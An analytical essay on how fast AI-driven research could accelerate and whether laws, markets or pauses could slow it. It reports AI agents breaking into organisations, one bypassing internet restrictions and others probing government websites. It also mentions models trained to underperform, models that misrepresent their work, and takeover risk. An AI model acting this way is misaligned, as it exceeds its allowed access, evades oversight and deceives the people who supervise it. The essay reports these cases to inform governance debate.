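Their data can't settle the question because they had 27 observations and assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may use different definitions of research, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second answer.

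Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether useful experiments must get larger as the leading models do. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. METR expected no significant shortage of computing for experiments in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The argument that computing for experiments could limit progress is probably the critics' best, but outsiders can't currently test it.

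**Tasks that resist automation.** Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of research tasks that require a human. Cheaper AI alone can't remove the human bottleneck, because research still needs the tasks that only humans can do. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks.

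*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* offers a partial reply. It finds that automation can offset diminishing returns because progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. Chan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if humans still had to do some tasks. But new hardware takes years to build, so the reply does little to support an eight-week takeoff.

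A leading training run can take three months or more, already longer than eight weeks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that the time can shrink that far.

He illustrates this with an old model in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed doubles four times in the first 3.75 years and then grows sixteenfold every year. It never becomes infinite, but that growth would still be far too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

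Ord's argument is mathematical, so METR's measurements don't affect it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a related limit on how much research a company can usefully do at the same time. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, and they can redesign the software around a model in seconds. Ord expects these quick methods to stop producing gains soon if the model itself stays the same. His analysis is therefore a good reason to doubt an eight-week takeoff, but a much weaker reason to doubt an eighteen-month one.

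### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these factors into one test. They estimate that a developer must get about 15% more research from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index before progress would speed up without more staff or chips. By their figures, each doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so those points must roughly double the research effort to keep the loop going.

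The true figure was probably lower when they published in September. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. That works out to about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is an overestimate.

METR's November assessment weakens this reassurance. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported a roughly twelvefold gain, three times the earlier figure. If the newer model scored less than eight points above the earlier one, that tripling would exceed 15% per point. These are self-reports from separate surveys, and a researcher's productivity can rise faster than total research effort, which also depends on chips. They make September's 9% a poor guide to the latest models, but they don't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

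The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort. If efficiency grew 1.4 times as fast as effort, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

### Does the world change as slowly as people adopt AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They expect separate delays in inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals and airlines adopt new technology cautiously because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators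 already supervise them.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary regulation has time to work, because officials can watch AI spread through an industry and correct problems as they appear. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. They oppose policies that restrict who can build powerful models, partly because these concentrate power in a few companies.

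There is good evidence that AI adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The blog Noahpinion argues more informally that superintelligence has in some sense arrived, yet the world remains much the same. It also warns that change may not stay gradual, because businesses often adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself.

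Physical experiments add another delay. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated AI agents that make discoveries by testing ideas. More intelligent agents chose better ideas but couldn't make a test run faster. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even a perfect agent took 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

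Luuk also tested what happens when an agent needs permission for some of its steps. In the digital version without permissions, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. When ten of the hundred steps required approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait for permission. The numbers depend on delays that Luuk chose, but they illustrate how an institution can slow down a much more intelligent agent.

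An AI developer can avoid most of these delays. It doesn't need to find customers, redesign a factory or get a medicine approved before it uses a model to improve the next one, and the company that grants the permissions also benefits from the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is far faster adoption than at the firms in the executive survey.

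Luuk accepts that purely digital work is the main exception to his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit theirs. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with writers of a well-known fast-takeoff scenario, they agreed that very advanced AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

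Slow adoption still matters after AI research has accelerated. A company with a superhuman AI researcher couldn't immediately manufacture new weapons or run a national economy, so governments might have months or years to limit what it built. They would have much less time to stop the company from losing control of the AI or using it for cyberattacks, since neither requires building anything physical.

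### Can markets act faster than the law?

Investors have power over AI developers because developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. But investors can't take back money they have already put in. Depositors could empty Silicon Valley Bank within days because the bank owed them cash on demand, whereas a shareholder who loses confidence in a developer can only sell the shares to somebody else, and the company keeps the money. A developer with a year's cash could finish an eight-week takeoff before it needed another investor.

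Investors may also want the company to go faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect that self-sustaining progress would make additional chips and data more profitable, which would attract more investment. Investors' expectations already help explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days.

Suppliers can act more quickly. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could in principle stop renting chips to Anthropic within hours, although breaking a contract might be expensive. Amazon would also lose money as an investor in Anthropic. In June, Amazon took its complaint about Fable 5 to the government rather than cutting off the chips.

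Customers can leave an AI developer in a day, but that would free chips for its research. Staff lose leverage as AI takes over their work, and insurers have little leverage unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

Public opposition affects AI developers by stopping data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. They think such barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. That is plausible if progress depends on adding chips every year, but not if a takeoff can run on existing chips.

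### Were the pauses of 2026 a response to pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training between July and September 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describe OpenAI's first pause, and *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers its second. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

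| Pause | Likely trigger | Days until the pause | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in, which began on 11 July | 38 at most | Two weeks for some training; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Both |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins disclosed on 30 July | 32 at most after disclosure | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September | 5 at most | No end date announced | Only what OpenAI judged safe, once it had new safeguards |

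The second row counts from the disclosure, which makes Anthropic look faster to respond. The faulty tests dated back to April, so if we count from the first of them, the company may have taken months to pause.

All three pauses were limited at first. OpenAI's summer pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic stopped only its riskier training environments and its outside cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's September pause began with the affected training run, but the company then said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved tools.

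A company can therefore stop dangerous work within five days, which is quick enough to matter even in an eight-week takeoff. It is less clear whether outside pressure made OpenAI pause. Hugging Face's announcement and the press coverage could have caused the summer pause, but Senator Hawley's investigation could not, because he opened it on 9 September, after that pause had ended. By late September, OpenAI also faced investigations by Hawley and the Federal Trade Commission, and the Associated Press linked the second pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

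OpenAI also had safety reasons to stop, and nobody outside the company can separate these from its fear of regulators. Nobody outside prevented it from restarting its largest run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Outside pressure may contribute to a company's decision to pause, but outsiders have no control over the pause if the company can end it whenever it likes.

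The pauses, which stopped some kinds of training for several weeks, also had little visible effect on the pace of research. Anthropic finished training two new models between August and October, and METR still measured a doubled pace over the past year, though progress might have been even faster without the pauses.

### What does it cost to be wrong?

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and some experts feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. Seven weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable instead. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about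 one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Ford acted as quickly as a fast takeoff would require, and he had a reasonable forecast. But he committed the country to mass vaccination before anyone knew whether the virus was spreading. A legislature could make a similar mistake with AI if it passed a strict law based on a forecast of fast takeoff and takeoff then lasted twenty years.

Unnecessary AI rules could delay medical cures and other benefits that Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. Some people would die waiting for those cures, and repealing the rules later wouldn't help them. Rules could also protect the largest developers from competition or give a president a way to punish critics.

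If governments dismiss a forecast that turns out to be right, they may lose the chance to prevent a disaster. Suppose a rule costs $50 billion a year in delayed benefits and, if a fast takeoff happens, cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by ten percentage points. The rule's expected benefit is $1 trillion in a fast takeoff and nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost if the chance of a fast takeoff that year is above 5%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should therefore reject a rule that someone who puts it at 20% should support.

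Expert forecasts differ by about that much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts estimated the chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Informed people have also underestimated recent progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

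Noahpinion argues that slowing AI down would achieve little even if the danger were real. Halving the pace of progress might only delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, and Noahpinion doubts that anyone could stop AI completely. But in those five extra years, a legislature that needs twelve months to respond could pass a law, see how it worked and correct it several times.

That advantage depends on the legislature correcting its mistakes. An expiry date on an emergency law is meant to force those corrections, but it may not work. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

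## Can rules adopted before a takeoff change how fast it goes?

Legislatures, courts and voters are slow only in comparison with the takeoff, so a rule that slowed the takeoff would make every other kind of governance more useful, including the kinds that take effect only after harm occurs. The rule would have to be in force before the takeoff began and restrain research as well as sales.

### What could a law limit?

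Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to meet conditions before they scale up automated research, such as robust monitoring of the AI systems that do it. They also suggest limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. A law could instead cap the chips a company uses for research, or require a review between model generations. Countries could also agree to adopt any of these measures.

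The effect of a cap on chips is the easiest to estimate. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, a developer with a fixed stock of chips takes 17 months to reach ten times its starting pace. The pace is proportional to the automated workforce raised to the power 1.40, so limiting research to half the chips would cut the pace to 38% and stretch the 17 months to about 45. If the pace were proportional to the workforce itself, it would take 34 months. In both cases, software would keep improving on the chips that remained legal to use.

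A limit on capability gains would apply whether progress came from chips, algorithms or automated researchers. But officials would have to measure capability precisely, and METR estimated only that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. If a law had forbidden more than a doubling, officials could not have told from this estimate whether Anthropic had broken it. A developer might also train a model to score below its true ability.

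Safety conditions slow a company only until it meets them, so it has good reason to invest in safety work but also a reason to lobby for easy conditions. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### How much would a fixed review slow research?

Suppose a company takes six weeks to build each generation of its model, a review takes four weeks, and nobody works on the next generation during the review. The company then produces a generation every ten weeks instead of every six, so research runs at 60% of its pace without the review. If AI later lets the company build a generation in one week, the same review makes the cycle five weeks long and cuts research to 20% of its pace without the review.

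A fixed review therefore has more effect as research speeds up. The company would still go from about five generations a year to about ten, but could never exceed 13 because each review takes four weeks. Ord showed that progress can't become infinite unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero, and a compulsory review would set a legal minimum for that time.

In practice, people and older models would probably continue some of the work. The table assumes that officials review one model at a time.

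| Work on the successor during the review | Pace with six-week generations | Pace with one-week generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Half speed | 75% | 25% |
| Full speed | 100% | 25% |

A company that produces a new model every six weeks loses no time to a four-week review if work on the next model continues at full speed. It would lose more in a takeoff where each model was much better at research than the last, because the older models it could still use during the review would be poor substitutes.

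The company could also save up its improvements and submit one greatly improved model instead of four slightly improved ones. Officials would then review its models less often, and each model would improve more on the last, so the law might also need to limit the size of each improvement.

If each AI generation takes 90 days and all work on its successor stops during the wait, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cut the pace to 87% of what it would otherwise be. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would cut it to between 50% and 60%.

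### Would a pause make the later rise steeper?

A pause in research may only postpone progress and make it faster afterward, because chips and ideas can keep accumulating during the pause. AI researchers call this buildup an overhang.

Chan and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a developer's chips double every year, and the takeoff ends when its software reaches the quality it would have reached in 17 months with a fixed number of chips. In the table, months count from the original start date, and the peak pace is a multiple of the pace on that date.

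| When the takeoff starts | Length | End | Peak pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year early | 19 months | Month 7 | 17 times |
| On the original date | 11 months | Month 11 | 24 times |
| A year late, and chips keep arriving | 5 months | Month 17 | 40 times |
| A year late, with no new chips during the pause | 11 months | Month 23 | 24 times |

If chips keep arriving during a twelve-month pause on research, the pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about six and a half months and makes the takeoff about half as long. If the pause covers chips too, it delays the end by the full twelve months and the takeoff is no faster. The objection is therefore strong against pausing research alone but much weaker against pausing both. Chip makers could still stockpile chips unless the law also limited production.

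Ideas are harder to freeze, because researchers can think and publish without a data centre. But testing many ideas about AI requires large experiments, and ideas about safety would accumulate too. A legislature might also reasonably accept a faster takeoff if it gained a year to pass a law.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the opposite possibility of starting a takeoff earlier so that its peak is lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that if developers improve algorithms sooner, fewer quick software gains will be left for the takeoff before it runs short of chips. People would also have longer to use AI advisers before the hardest decisions. In the table, starting a year earlier lengthens the takeoff from 11 months to 19 and lowers the peak by about a quarter.

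The drawback is that the takeoff ends four months sooner and everyone loses a year of preparation. Nobody could reverse the decision if the estimates were wrong. The argument is also convenient for companies that want to go faster anyway. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that an early start would probably make takeoff slower because there would be less of an overhang. A year later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for chip production, which would have made the overhang larger.

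### Who wants to slow down, and by how much?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly without halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much about those dangers from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would therefore greatly reduce the risk.

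His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of development, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic has started on the first step. Six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

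In his November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei claims without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. Others think Amodei's plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says it trusts the regulator too much and would help the leading companies shut out rivals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

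In his Hinton Lectures in November, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion.

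Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and rules to slow down more sharply later. This conflicts with the case for an early start, partly over whether preparation is more useful before a takeoff or during it. Christiano's plan also depends on how many chips accumulate while governments prepare these measures, because a larger stock would mean a faster takeoff to restrain.

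*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently ban AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

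Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including a system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Today's models sometimes misrepresent their work, so the bill, read strictly, might outlaw products already on sale.

The pause could be long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years after Congress created it in 2010. A developer that doubled its number of chips every year would have more than five times as many after a pause of that length. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls but no limit on the chips that American companies can buy.

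The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act on superintelligence but prefers a more measured approach. Casar says some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

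*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, starts from such an agreement between the United States and China. Even with this slowdown, change would be very fast by historical standards. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have more time to prevent a disaster, but would still face enormous social change within about a decade.

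### Could one country slow down alone?

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. If an American law cut research to 60% of its pace, the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would become 28. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so the 11-month delay would use up all or nearly all of it.

The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Kornbluh says these developers have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy the models. A rule that delayed American releases would leave them less to copy, though it wouldn't stop their own research.

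President Trump rejects slowing AI down. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations in September. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. According to Kornbluh, he later said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology.

His government is nevertheless talking to China. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Reporting incidents would not slow anyone's research, and it begins only after something has gone wrong, but it could build some of the trust that an agreement on pace would need. Representative Ro Khanna wants the two governments to go further and agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

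Chinese distrust is another obstacle. The state-run *Global Times* attacked Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to combine coordination with strict controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they make the offer less attractive to China, which would have to accept it.

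Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about how few people would need to agree. He told Reed in an interview that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down. Involving so few people makes a deal easier to negotiate, but each side would still need to check that the other was keeping it.

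An agreement could also lead developers to hide their research. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. If a law applied only to releases, companies could hide their research without breaking it. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Research would then continue at the same speed, but outsiders would know less about it.

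### Has any rule slowed frontier AI yet?

There is no good evidence that a law has slowed the leading developers. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, even though California's SB 53 and the EU's rules became enforceable in that time. Neither law tries to limit the pace of research, so this doesn't show whether a law that did would work.

Export controls provide the best evidence that a rule can hold a developer back. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek was behind the leaders, and it responded partly by making its software more efficient. The controls were also meant to slow a rival, which is politically much easier than slowing domestic companies.

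Governments have slowed other kinds of research at home. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, and didn't lift the pause until December 2017. It had direct control over those experiments because it paid for them, whereas AI developers rely mostly on private money.

The clearest slowdown at a leading AI company is voluntary. Anthropic has postponed its next main training run to January, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial". He says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, but no law requires it to. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's announcement, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in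 *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.
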